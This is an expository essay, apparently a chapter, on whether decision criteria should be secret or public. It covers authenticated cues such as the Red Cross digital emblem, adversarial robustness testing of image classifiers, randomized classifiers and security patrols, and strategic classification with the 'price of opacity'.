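3. The gate checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, that the time is within the last two seconds and that the key isn't on a list of stolen ones.

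A recording of yesterday's reply fails because it contains the wrong number. An enemy who captures the gate finds only public keys, which can't sign anything. If the gate and the ambulances shared a password instead, an enemy who captured the gate could forge replies.

The signature achieves nothing if drivers can get in without it. On the original score sheet, the painted cross and the lights still earn 5 points, so the painted lorry gets in without a transponder. The hospital therefore has to change the points, for example to 5 for a valid reply and 2 each for the cross and the lights. The cross and lights then earn only 4, so the hospital searches every vehicle that doesn't give a valid reply.

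Ambulances with broken transponders now have to wait. If 2% of transponders are out of order and 50 ambulances arrive each day, one ambulance a day will be delayed. A spare transponder in every ambulance would reduce this to one in 50 days, provided that the two fail independently. But authentication only prevents an enemy from imitating a cue, not from suppressing it, so jamming could still send every ambulance to the search queue, even those with spares.

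An enemy can also get a valid reply without knowing the key. Suppose one accomplice waits near a real ambulance three kilometres away while another drives the lorry up to the gate. Their radios relay the gate's query to the ambulance and bring back its reply, which is genuine and recent. The extra distance adds only 20 microseconds, so the reply still arrives within the two-second limit. More precise timing is difficult because a delay of one millisecond could mean either that the transponder took longer to sign or that it is 150 kilometres further away. Distance-bounding protocols avoid this problem by timing a rapid exchange of single bits that require almost no calculation. A simpler remedy is to have the transponder display the gate's name and reply only when the crew press a button, which a crew three kilometres from the gate would have no reason to do.

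A stolen transponder passes every check until its certificate expires or the gate learns of the theft. The thief therefore has

*W* = min(*e*, *d* + *u*),

where *e* is the time left on the certificate, *d* is the time it takes to notice the theft and *u* is the time it takes to update the gate's list. With seven days left on the certificate, one day to notice and two to update the list, the thief has three days. Certificates that last only 24 hours would reduce this to one day at most, but an ambulance that couldn't reach the health authority for a day would lose its access. This is the difficulty with changing keys on campaign that Kerckhoffs warned about.

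### The Red Cross digital emblem

The digital emblem that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing is an authenticated cue of this kind. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a January draft, describes one proposed design, in which the emblem is a signed statement that a particular system is under legal protection. The emblem identifies the system by its domain name or internet address and gives the dates between which the statement is valid, about 31 days apart in the draft's example. States and other authorities can add endorsements, which are signed statements that a key belongs to an organisation entitled to issue emblems. Organisations must record their main keys in public logs. Those who check an emblem decide which authorities to trust.

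Copying this emblem to another server is pointless because the emblem names the system it protects, whereas a painted red cross looks just as valid on any lorry.

Fainchtein and colleagues explain why preventing forgery isn't enough. Armed forces will look for the emblem only if they can do so without alerting the target to an attack. The hospital gate can openly query an ambulance, but an attacker who queried a hospital's server might reveal the coming attack. A statement that the hospital publishes in advance is easier to check discreetly. The hospital must also be able to remove the emblem if displaying it becomes too dangerous, and then someone could present an old copy as if it were still in use. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) proposes instead that the protected device generate a new proof of its status each time. Its security model treats both sides of the conflict as adversaries.

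According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, the ICRC presented a prototype of the emblem on 9 July 2026 that it had developed with the university ETH Zurich, and several national Red Cross societies had already tested it. The emblem needs several more years of testing and refinement before it can be used. States also have to add it to the law of war, by amending the annex that specifies the flashing blue light or negotiating a new protocol. Nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost. ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that a conference in Wuzhen, China, selected the project as an outstanding case in November.

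Technical standards are at an early stage too. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group on digital emblems. The group's charter, in *Digital Emblems (diem)*, limits its initial work to systems that have domain names and excludes discovery through QR codes, Bluetooth and other short-range methods. An ambulance at a gate would therefore need a separate standard. In early July the IETF listed only one document that the group had adopted, a requirements draft rather than a protocol.

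Even a finished emblem won't stop an attacker who chooses to ignore it. Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the aim is to keep attackers from claiming they didn't know.

### Cues that cost too much to fake

Some cues remain reliable without a key because they are expensive to imitate. When everyone knows the criteria, uncertainty no longer puts fakers off, so the expense has to do so. Let *c*_F be the cost of the cue to a faker, *V* the gain from each deception and *n* the number of times the faker can use the cue. Let *c*_H be the cost to an honest user and *B* the honest user's benefit. The cue works if

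*c*_F > *nV* and *c*_H < *B*.

Suppose the gate opens only if its camera can see a fitted stretcher and a ventilator, which together cost 150 units. Real ambulances already have them. The supplier gains 100 units each time he avoids the queue, so the equipment isn't worth buying for one trip but is for two. A bomber destroys the equipment in the explosion, so he has to buy it again for each attack. The cost deters a bomber who values an attack at 100 units but not one who values it at 1,000.

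*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) inadvertently gives an example of a cue that is easy to fake. It suggests putting radio tags on all portable weapons so that autonomous weapons could spare any unit without a tag. A soldier who knew this rule could get protection by removing the tag.

The pressure mines of 1944 used a much better cue, because a ship's effect on water pressure was far harder to imitate than its magnetic field.

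### Independent sensors

Requiring several cues forces an enemy to fake them all at once, as Germany's combined magnetic and acoustic mines did, but it also makes the action easier to prevent by suppressing cues. If an agent acts when it detects any *m* of *k* equally important cues, an enemy must fake *m* of them to trigger the action and suppress *k* − *m* + 1 to prevent it.

| Rule | Cues to fake | Cues to suppress |
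|---|---|---|
| Any 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 5 | 5 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to *k* + 1. Therefore, with a fixed set of sensors, the designer can make imitation harder only by making suppression easier. Adding two sensors lets the designer increase both numbers by one.

The sensors also have to be independent, meaning that fooling one doesn't help to fool another. Suppose a decoy has a 60% chance of fooling a camera, a 50% chance of fooling a heat sensor and a 40% chance of fooling a radar. It fools all three 12% of the time if these chances are independent, but 40% of the time if every decoy that fools the radar also fools the other two.

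Hinck and colleagues propose combining several signals to protect hospitals from autonomous weapons. The hospital would transmit a radar signal, and a weapon that received it would calculate where it came from, look up that position in a database of protected sites, and send a radio query to a tag at the hospital. If the tag replied, the weapon would have to break off its attack. An enemy would find it hard to fake all of this, but losing the database connection alone could leave a real hospital's status unclear. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide such cases, though this would require a working link to the weapon.

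### Testing with the criteria known

To find out whether criteria remain safe after disclosure, designers have to give them to someone who will try hard to defeat them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how easily such tests can mislead. An attacker who knows an image classifier usually starts with its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Some defences made the gradient useless, for example by rounding pixel values, so standard attacks failed and the defences looked strong.

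Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, presented at a leading 2018 conference, that had supposedly withstood attackers with full knowledge of how they worked. Seven relied on misleading gradients. When calculating gradients, the researchers replaced the troublesome steps with smooth approximations and averaged over any random choices. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The designers had published how their defences worked, but their own tests had missed the weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test each one against attacks adapted to it.

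Researchers now commonly start with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Three use the gradient and the fourth only submits queries. If the query attack does better than the others, the gradient is probably misleading. Some attacks still failing when testers let them change the image without limit is another warning sign. Testers then design new attacks for each defence, because good results against a fixed set may only show that the designer prepared for that set. For cameras used outdoors, they also need to print the altered patterns and photograph them from different distances and angles and in different light.

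A mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a model classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning answer has probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than

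*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, so it satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle, but only for very small changes. A coat of paint on a lorry is far outside the limit.

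Even with a perfect camera, the gate would admit a lorry with a red cross painted on it, because the camera would correctly detect the cross. The hospital therefore has to test the whole gate, by giving testers the score sheet and having them try to get a lorry they have painted through it.

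## Randomizing the criteria

A hospital that can't fit every ambulance with a keyed transponder can still publish several score sheets and pick one at random for each vehicle, so that an enemy can't predict which one will apply. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The player gives each option a probability and picks one at random, according to those probabilities, each time they have to act. A player with a pure strategy always picks the same option.

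A mixed strategy keeps only the draw secret, not the score sheets themselves, and the draw has most of the qualities of a good cryptographic key. The hospital can replace it freely, and knowing yesterday's draw doesn't help anyone predict today's. But the draw is a short key, so anyone can correctly guess a draw between two equally likely sheets half the time.

The draw also has to be unpredictable. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) advise generating it from a random cryptographic key. A guard who chooses the sheet each morning will probably fall into habits that an enemy can learn, such as never using the same sheet three days running.

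### A gate with two rules

Suppose the hospital has two rules for judging vehicles. Rule A relies mainly on markings and lights, and rule B on the vehicle's shape and the sound of its engine. An enemy has time to prepare only one disguise. Weather and workmanship affect the result, so no disguise is certain to work. The enemy's chances of getting in are:

| | Rule A in force | Rule B in force |
|---|---|---|
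| Disguise made for A | 80% | 20% |
| Disguise made for B | 10% | 60% |

If the hospital always uses rule A and the enemy knows it, the enemy gets in 80% of the time. If it always uses rule B, the figure is 60%, so B is the better fixed rule.

Now let *q* be the chance that the hospital judges a vehicle by rule A. Raising *q* helps an enemy who prepared for A and hurts one who prepared for B. The enemy's best result is therefore lowest when both disguises do equally well:

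80*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 10*q* + 60(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 4/11, or about 36%, and each disguise then succeeds about 42% of the time. The hospital has cut the enemy's chances from 60% to 42% by sometimes using its worse rule. It has to choose the odds carefully, because tossing a fair coin would let the disguise made for A succeed 50% of the time.

Whether the 18 points matter depends on the attacker. Suppose a bomber values getting in at 300 units, spends 20 on a disguise and would lose another 300 if he failed. An attack is worthwhile to him only if his chance of getting in is above 320/600, or about 53%, so he would attack a gate that always used rule B but not one that used the mixture. The supplier with the tinned food needs only a 20% chance, so he would try in either case.

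### Publishing the odds

The hospital loses nothing by posting the odds on the fence. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, provided that there are two players with a finite number of options each. Let *S* be the enemy's average success rate. The theorem states that

min over the hospital's odds of (max over disguises of *S*) = max over the enemy's odds of (min over rules of *S*).

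On the left, the hospital announces its odds and the enemy picks the best reply. On the right, the enemy announces how often it will prepare each disguise and the hospital picks the best reply. Since the two sides are equal, neither player loses by announcing first.

At the gate both sides come to 42%. No disguise does better against the hospital's odds, even for an enemy who has read them, and an enemy who hasn't can still secure 42% by preparing for rule A five times in eleven, because that mixture does equally well against both rules. Keeping the odds secret would help the hospital only against an enemy who chose badly, such as one who always prepared for A because 80% is the largest number in the table.

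The theorem also explains why the loss from disclosure that Fenaux and colleagues measured came only from giving up the random mixture. If the defender had published the odds and kept each draw secret, the loss would have been zero in all 18 of their comparisons. The best mixtures of defended and undefended models used an undefended model only 0.56% to 21.53% of the time, so giving up the mixture made little difference. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing several unrelated defences would help much more, but they didn't test this.

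Real conflicts are rarely zero-sum. When an attack fails, the bomber loses a lorry and a driver, but the hospital's patients don't gain from his loss. Announcing the odds can then deter attackers, as announcing a defence can, because a bomber who needs a 53% chance will stay away from a gate that offers 42% only if he knows the odds. Game theorists call this advantage of announcing first "commitment power", as Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of how people adapt to automated decisions. The bomber also has to believe the announcement, and he may not if the hospital has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

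### How the gain disappears

All of this assumes that the enemy has to choose a disguise before learning the result of the draw. Suppose the hospital draws once each morning, and guards switch on a microphone by the road only on rule B days. An enemy with both disguises ready can check whether the microphone is on before choosing one. It gets in 80% of the time on 36% of days and 60% of the time on the rest, or 67% overall. A draw the enemy can detect is therefore worse for the hospital than always using rule B.

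Repeated attempts do almost as much damage. If a refused driver can simply turn round and try again, five tries at 42% give

1 − (1 − 0.42)⁵ ≈ 93%.

Always using rule B would give the enemy 99%, so the mixture's advantage has shrunk from 18 points to 6. Drawing the rule once a day instead of once per vehicle shrinks it further, because the enemy can send two lorries made for A and three made for B on the same day, and at least one gets in about 96% of the time.

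The mixture also fails if one disguise suits both rules. Suppose the enemy spends more and builds a lorry that gets in 55% of the time under either rule. Whatever the odds of using each rule, this enemy can get in at least 55% of the time, which is only 5 points better for the defender than rule B alone. A disguise that worked 60% of the time under both rules would remove the gain. Adding more sheets doesn't help unless they require different things, because a lorry with paint and lights gets past fifty sheets that all accept those features as easily as it gets past one.

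An enemy can look for such a disguise by averaging results over many random draws. Each verdict depends partly on luck, but 100 trials of the same disguise show its overall success rate to within about 10 percentage points. The enemy can then alter the disguise and see whether the rate goes up. This takes a great many lorries at a gate, but little time on a computer with a copy of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging to defeat randomized image defences.

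### Randomized classifiers

Much of the theory comes from Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They considered a defender who chooses at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker prepares one input carefully for one classifier. It always fools that classifier, and fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The calculation is the same as at the gate, but the table is now symmetric, so the best odds are exactly 50:50 and the attacker succeeds with probability

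1 − Δ/2.

Two classifiers that disagree on 10% of inputs would still let through 95% of such attacks. Good classifiers seldom disagree because both are usually right, so the defender gains less by mixing more accurate classifiers. Vorobeychik and Li do not go as far as recommending less accurate ones. They also note that an attacker who finds an input that fools both classifiers will always succeed, however often the defender uses each one.

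They reached nearly the opposite conclusion about indiscriminate attacks, such as bulk spam, in which the attacker alters a broad class of inputs without tailoring any of them. Against these attacks, the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier, because randomizing would add the worse classifier's ordinary mistakes and do little to hinder the attacker.

Randomizing between classifiers makes the defender's verdicts harder to imitate, but again only to the extent that the classifiers differ. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses one with probability *p* and the other the rest of the time. The attacker's best single imitation then disagrees with the defender's verdicts on Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of inputs, or 5% for a 50:50 mixture with Δ = 10%. Vorobeychik and Li tested this on spam filters by splitting the features into two groups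 and training a filter on each. Randomizing between the filters made imitation less accurate, but the advantage faded with more training data because the two filters became more alike.

Researchers working on images mostly randomized the input instead, by adding noise or cropping each picture at random before classifying it. Sharad and colleagues tested three such defences. In one test on CIFAR-10, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, adding noise raised accuracy on altered pictures from 21% to 49% but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 95% to 85%. When the attacker knew everything except the random draw, all three defences failed, and the randomness only slowed the attack down. Without it, fewer than 20 steps of calculation produced pictures that the classifier mislabelled with 80% confidence, while the noisiest defence required about 140 steps to reach 60%. The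 extra steps could matter to an attacker who has to respond in real time, but not to one who has a few hours.

Mixing whole classifiers looked more promising. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved that, in its model, for any fixed classifier there is a mixture that does better in the worst case. It also proposed a practical defence of this type, which two groups of researchers soon broke. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), the attacks researchers had used to test such mixtures could miss damaging alterations, so the mixtures had looked safer than they were.

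Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Their attacker knows both classifiers and the odds, and tailors an alteration to each picture. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of pictures on which the attacker can fool each classifier. Let *s* be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but can't fool both with the same alteration. Mixing helps if and only if

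*s* > |*η*₁ − *η*₂|.

The best odds are then 50:50, and the attacker succeeds on ½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *s*) of pictures. If the attacker can fool the classifiers on 50% and 55% of pictures and *s* is 15%, mixing lowers the attacker's success rate to 45%. If *s* is only 4%, the defender should always use the better classifier. The broken defence of 2020 used its second classifier 10% of the time, but under this result that can never be the only best choice. The gate's odds can be uneven because the enemy doesn't know in advance whether a disguise will work, whereas this attacker knows for every picture which alteration fools which classifier.

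In theory, a mixture of four equally robust classifiers could cut the attacker's success to a quarter. In an experiment with four classifiers on CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag reduced it from 51.3% to 47.9%, whereas a quarter would have been about 13%. Alterations that fool one classifier tend to fool the others, which keeps *s* small. A fixed, public system that consulted four classifiers on every picture resisted attack just as well as the random draw, but needed four times the computation.

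More recent results are better. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes a randomized classifier that labelled 76.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly against an attacker who had full knowledge of the model and averaged over 20 draws. The best earlier randomized defence reached 71.3% in that type of test. The paper's title attributes the result to a new training method, so the randomness may account for only part of it. A stronger attack could also lower the figure, as has happened with most earlier defences of this kind.

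### Checks too expensive to make every time

A gate could also choose at random which cues to check. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many small classifiers on different sets of features and pick a few at random for each input. They report that, in tests on synthetic data, attackers needed more queries to get past this system.

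Suppose a hospital gate checks a random five of ten cues each time and requires all five. If it always checked the same five, an enemy could fake those and ignore the rest. With a random choice, an enemy lorry with eight faked cues gets in only when neither missing cue is checked, which happens in 56 of the 252 possible choices, or 22%. But an ambulance with one broken cue has to wait half the time. If the hospital can easily check all ten cues, it would do better to check them all and accept any nine. That fixed rule always refuses the lorry and never delays the ambulance. Random checks make sense when the hospital can't check every cue, for instance because each check takes a guard ten minutes.

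Police at Los Angeles International Airport were short of officers in this way. In August 2007 they began using software from the University of Southern California to randomly choose the places and times of road checkpoints and the terminals that dog teams would patrol. Its designers assumed that an attacker might watch the airport for weeks and learn how likely each choice was, but would have to plan an attack without knowing that day's choices. US air marshals later used related software to choose which flights to guard.

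Suppose one dog team guards two terminals, and an undetected attack would be worth 100 units to the attacker at the large terminal and 50 at the small one. If the team spends a share *x* of its time at the large terminal, the attacker can expect 100(1 − *x*) there and 50*x* at the small one. These are equal when *x* = 2/3, which limits the attacker to about 33 units. Always guarding the large terminal, or choosing by a fair coin toss, would allow 50. Vorobeychik and Li note that security schedules usually shift the odds gradually in this way, whereas the answers they found for classifiers were all-or-nothing. Patrols also avoid the main weakness of randomized classifiers, because an attack on one terminal doesn't also hit the other. The number of attacks the schedule prevented is hard to estimate because there is no record of the attackers it deterred.

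Navies get a similar effect by mixing the settings of their mines. If every mine in a field has a ship count of four, meaning it lets four ships pass before it fires, an enemy who recovers one knows that five sweeps will clear the channel. If crews spread the ship counts evenly from one to sixteen, five sweeps remove only a quarter of the mines, and the enemy needs seventeen to be sure. When American aircraft mined Japanese waters in 1945, planners mixed firing mechanisms, ship counts and arming delays. They didn't need to assign the settings at random, because a sweeping crew that can't tell which mine lies where faces the same uncertainty.

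Randomizing a threshold can also spare honest people. Lisý et al. (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, found that randomly varying the threshold at which a network intrusion detector raises an alarm forces attackers to use less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected loss. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) likewise finds that its best defence amounts to a random choice among threshold rules.

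Suppose a company wants to stop a thief from copying more than 25 gigabytes a day out of its network. A fixed limit of 25 does this, but it also stops every honest employee who needs to send 40. The company could instead set the limit at random each day, so that a transfer of *x* gigabytes gets through with probability 25/*x* for any *x* above 25. A thief who tries to take 50 succeeds half the time, and one who tries to take 100 succeeds a quarter of the time, so both average 25 a day. An honest employee who needs to send 40 gets through 62.5% of the time.

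Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, object that randomized systems still reveal too much over time. If the random draws collectively use every cue, a patient attacker eventually learns to imitate them all, and the defender has no cue left for detecting fakes. They recommend keeping some informative features hidden. A hospital following this advice might record engine sounds without using them to control the gate. Someone checking the recordings could then identify a lorry with perfect markings by its sound.

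### Treating like cases differently

A randomized gate may admit one ambulance and hold an identical one for a search a minute later. Only luck decides which patient is delayed, and most people expect an official decision to depend on more than luck.

One reply is that both ambulances faced the same odds. People accept this reasoning when they draw lots for jury service or for a scarce medicine. A draw also prevents guards from choosing whom to search by accent or skin colour. But a jury lottery shares out a burden that somebody has to bear, so the hospital must show that somebody has to wait. If it could search every vehicle in thirty seconds, or afford transponders, equal odds would be a weak justification for a patient's death.

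The example of the 40-gigabyte transfer suggests a better reply. The fixed limit stopped every employee who needed to send that much. The draw treats those employees differently from one another, but it lets most of them through and leaves none worse off than before. This reply works only when the alternative is a stricter rule for everyone. It doesn't cover a hospital that sometimes uses rule A if that rule delays ambulances that rule B would have admitted. Suppose A wrongly holds up 4% of ambulances, B holds up 2%, and the mixture holds up 2.7%. More patients then wait than under B alone, and the only reason is to confuse the enemy.

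A hospital can limit the harm by choosing what to randomize. It could admit every vehicle that passes a fixed rule, and randomly select only which ones to check again once the patient is inside. The second check might delay the ambulance crew by ten minutes without delaying the patient.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) holds that critical decisions should always give the same input the same answer, and it shows how to remove the inconsistency. The designer makes many random draws in advance, keeps them fixed and follows the majority of their verdicts. Suppose the hospital has a huge stock of varied score sheets, and any one disguise fools 40% of them. If it picks 101 sheets at random and goes by their majority vote, a given disguise has only about a 2% chance of working. But because the sheets no longer change, an attacker who can choose among 1,000 disguises will probably find one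 that works. With 401 sheets, the chance that any of the 1,000 works falls below 3%. In general, the number of draws has to grow with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker.

The resulting rule is fixed and treats identical ambulances identically. Like every other kind of mixing, it works only if no disguise fools too many of the rules. A disguise that fooled 60% of them would beat the vote almost every time.

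### Testing and predicting a random machine

Randomization makes a gate harder to test. A test lorry that a fixed gate refuses today will probably be refused tomorrow, but a randomized gate may have refused it by chance. Testers would need about 1,000 trials to measure a success rate of 42% to within 3 points. Randomization also makes a machine less predictable for commanders and the people living nearby, who want to know what it will do next, not just the odds.

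Testers can avoid most of this work by testing the rules separately. They turn off the random draw, test each rule, and then check that the random generator produces the right odds. The work grows with the number of rules, which is a reason to have few of them. If the generator starts from a recorded key and the deployer keeps the record of draws, investigators can also rerun any past decision exactly.

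Predictability is harder to restore, since randomizing is meant to make the machine unpredictable. The deployer can still promise what the machine will never do, by requiring every rule in the set to be acceptable on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that a mixture is never easier to attack on average than its weakest member, so if every member meets the required standard, the mixture does too. But each person is subject to a single rule, not the average. A weapon that treated a red cross as protected under rule B but not under rule A would be unlawful whenever it used rule A, however good its overall record.

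This requirement rules out some mixtures that are mathematically optimal. In one comparison by Fenaux and colleagues, the best strategy was to run an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which lowered the attacker's success by 0.34 percentage points. A hospital that did this would have to explain to the families of anyone killed while the undefended model was running that it had a better model and had chosen not to use it.

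## What secrecy costs people who act in good faith

If the score sheet is public, enemies can learn what to fake, but honest drivers can also learn how to get in. Suppose an ambulance crew approaches the hospital gate at night with a patient in the back. They have turned off the siren and lights to avoid drawing fire, and the transponder because an enemy could trace its replies. The camera detects the red cross, which earns 3 points, but the gate stays shut until guards have searched the vehicle. If the crew had known that a valid reply was worth 4 points, they would have switched the transponder on for the last hundred metres and scored 7.

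Keeping the decision criteria secret may keep some bombs out of a hospital, but it also stops some ambulances. A hospital that counts only the bombs it keeps out will overestimate the benefit of secrecy.

### When honest people have to guess

Strategic classification is the study of how to judge people who can change their features in response to the rule used to judge them. In the standard version, which Podimata traces to a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, the decision-maker publishes a rule. Each person then makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, if acceptance is worth the effort. The decision-maker expects this and so sets a stricter rule.

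Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose credit score would be 600 or more without any tricks. Anyone can add up to 50 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, but adding more would cost them more than the loan is worth. The bank publishes a cut-off of 650. Everyone at 600 or above can reach it and nobody below 600 can, so the bank makes no mistakes. But this works only because qualified people use the tricks too, and an applicant at 620 who doesn't use them won't get a loan.

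If the bank hides the cut-off, applicants have to guess how many points to add. Suppose applicants with honest scores of 600 or more deserve a loan, and the bank sets the cut-off at 650 because applicants can add up to 50 points. If they all guess that the cut-off is 640, those between 600 and 640 add just enough to reach 640, those between 640 and 650 add nothing, and the bank turns all of them down. If honest scores are spread evenly from 500 to 800, only 3% of applicants fall between the guess and the real cut-off, yet the bank wrongly refuses 17%. A guess of 660 does less harm. The 3% of applicants between 600 and 610 give up because they think 660 is out of reach, and those between 650 and 660 go to needless expense to raise their scores.

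Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error the price of opacity. Let *f* be the real rule and *f̂* people's guess at it. Let err(*f*, *g*) be the share of people the decision-maker misjudges when using *f* while they respond as though the rule were *g*. The price of opacity is

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

For the guess of 640, it is 17 percentage points. The small error in the guess has a large effect because people who respond to a rule cluster at the score they think they have to reach. If that score is slightly too low, everyone who stopped there fails.

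Ghalme and colleagues proved that, in their model, secrecy changes decisions only by turning acceptances into refusals. It therefore increases the error rate by the share of people who are qualified and lose out, minus the share who are unqualified and lose out. Any unqualified person whom the published rule accepts is already one of its errors, so the second share cannot exceed that rule's error rate. The increase must therefore be positive if the total share losing out is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

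### How high the price can be

In their first simulation, Ghalme and colleagues gave each person a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. People above 0 were qualified, and anyone could raise their number by up to 2. Each person had to work out the hidden rule from a sample of other people's features and results. With a few examples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, meaning that secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error rate. It fell to about 0.3 with 100 examples and hardly any further with 4,096.

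The guesses were almost perfect after about 30 examples, but the loss from secrecy stayed high because the best cut-off in this set-up is 2, and about 48% of people are qualified but start below it. They raise their number exactly as far as they think necessary, so a guess that is even slightly too low makes all of them fail. Anyone who left a safety margin would lose much less, and real applicants who badly need a loan would probably leave one.

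A second experiment used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated borrowers could alter six features, including how much of their card limit they used and how many credit inquiries they had made. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had few examples, and still by about 4 when each had 4,096, far more than any real borrower is likely to have. Among qualified borrowers who would have passed under disclosure, about half failed when they were poorly informed. The experiment doesn't show how often real people lose loans because of secrecy, since the borrowers' behaviour was simulated and Ghalme and colleagues took Prosper's own risk ratings as the truth about who was qualified.

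Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so the researchers could simulate how a borrower's contacts affected the outcome. In the simulation, one borrower would have got a loan without changing her application, but nearly all her contacts had been turned down, so she changed it and was rejected as a result. Another could have qualified with little effort, but she had too few contacts to find that out and gave up.

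Secrecy at the hospital gate would affect people just as unevenly. Crews from a large aid organisation can compare notes about which ambulances got through, but a villager with an injured neighbour in his pickup has nobody to ask. An enemy who sends empty lorries and pools the results may know more about the criteria than any of them.

### Hidden rules that keep changing

Secrecy creates a further difficulty when a decision-maker keeps correcting the rule, because people go on responding to earlier versions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and can change the rule after each one. People don't know the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, much as university applicants know previous years' cut-offs. They respond to a weighted average of those earlier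 rules, in which each rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it, where *γ* is between 0 and 1.

Compared with publishing each rule, hiding it multiplies the bound on mistakes, the most that a decision-maker might make in the worst case, by

1/(1 − *γ*) or *k*,

depending on the circumstances. Here *k* is the largest number of different sets of features that people can alter to look like the same one. If *γ* is 0.5, the first factor is 2. If people have longer memories and *γ* is 0.9, it is 10.

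The first factor is roughly the number of past rules that still influence people, and so roughly how long their behaviour takes to catch up with a correction. The second concerns what the decision-maker can learn from a mistake. Under a published rule, drivers who know they can't pass have no reason to disguise their vehicles, so a vehicle that fails looks like what it is. Under a hidden rule, they may try a disguise. If vans, buses, pickups and lorries can all be disguised to look alike, *k* is at least 4, and a hospital that has wrongly refused one of them can't tell which kind it was or how to correct the rule.

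These are worst cases, and Shao and colleagues assume that the rules involve no randomness and that some perfect rule exists. A decision-maker who used that perfect rule from the start would make no mistakes, even while hiding it. The extra mistakes come from changing the rule while people are still responding to earlier versions.

Yet a hospital that relies on secrecy has to keep changing its score sheet, because enemies work each one out. If it writes a new sheet every three weeks, an ambulance that comes once a month will always be using an old one. The hospital can reduce this harm by keeping the requirements that honest crews must act on, such as switching on the transponder, and changing only the rest.

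### Telling people part of the rule

Decision-makers can also disclose just enough to guide qualified people. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, assume that people start with beliefs about what the rule might be. The decision-maker can rule out some of these possibilities, as long as the real rule remains. For example, a lender might reveal that it doesn't consider collateral.

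Suppose the bank's cut-off is 630 and it can't change it. Applicants think any cut-off from 580 to 680 is equally likely, and each point they add costs them one-fiftieth of what the loan is worth. According to the formula that Cohen and colleagues derived for such cases, the results are:

| What the bank announces | Who gets a loan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Honest score of at least 630 | Refuses qualified people between 600 and 630 |
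| The cut-off is 630 | Honest score above 580 | Lends to unqualified people between 580 and 600 |
| The cut-off is between 620 and 650 | Honest score above 600 | None |

If the bank says nothing, each added point raises an applicant's chance of approval by 1 percentage point but costs 2% of the loan's value, so nobody tries to raise their score. Once the range of possible cutoffs is only 30 points wide, each point within it adds over 3 percentage points, so applicants who started above 600 gain by going all the way to 650. For everyone else, reaching 650 would cost at least the loan's full value.

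A bank free to move its cut-off could get the same result by setting it at 650 and publishing it. Partial disclosure is more useful when no published cut-off would work. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and anyone can add up to 1 point. The ideal published cut-off would be 2.9, but nobody can score more than 2. The best available published cut-off is 2, which classifies only 55% of people correctly.

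If people instead believe there is a 90% chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, setting it at 2 judges everyone correctly. Someone already at 1.8 or above would expect moving up to 2 to raise their chance of passing by only 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if they are already above 1.9. But this works only if people are 90% sure of something false, and they would soon stop believing it if they compared results.

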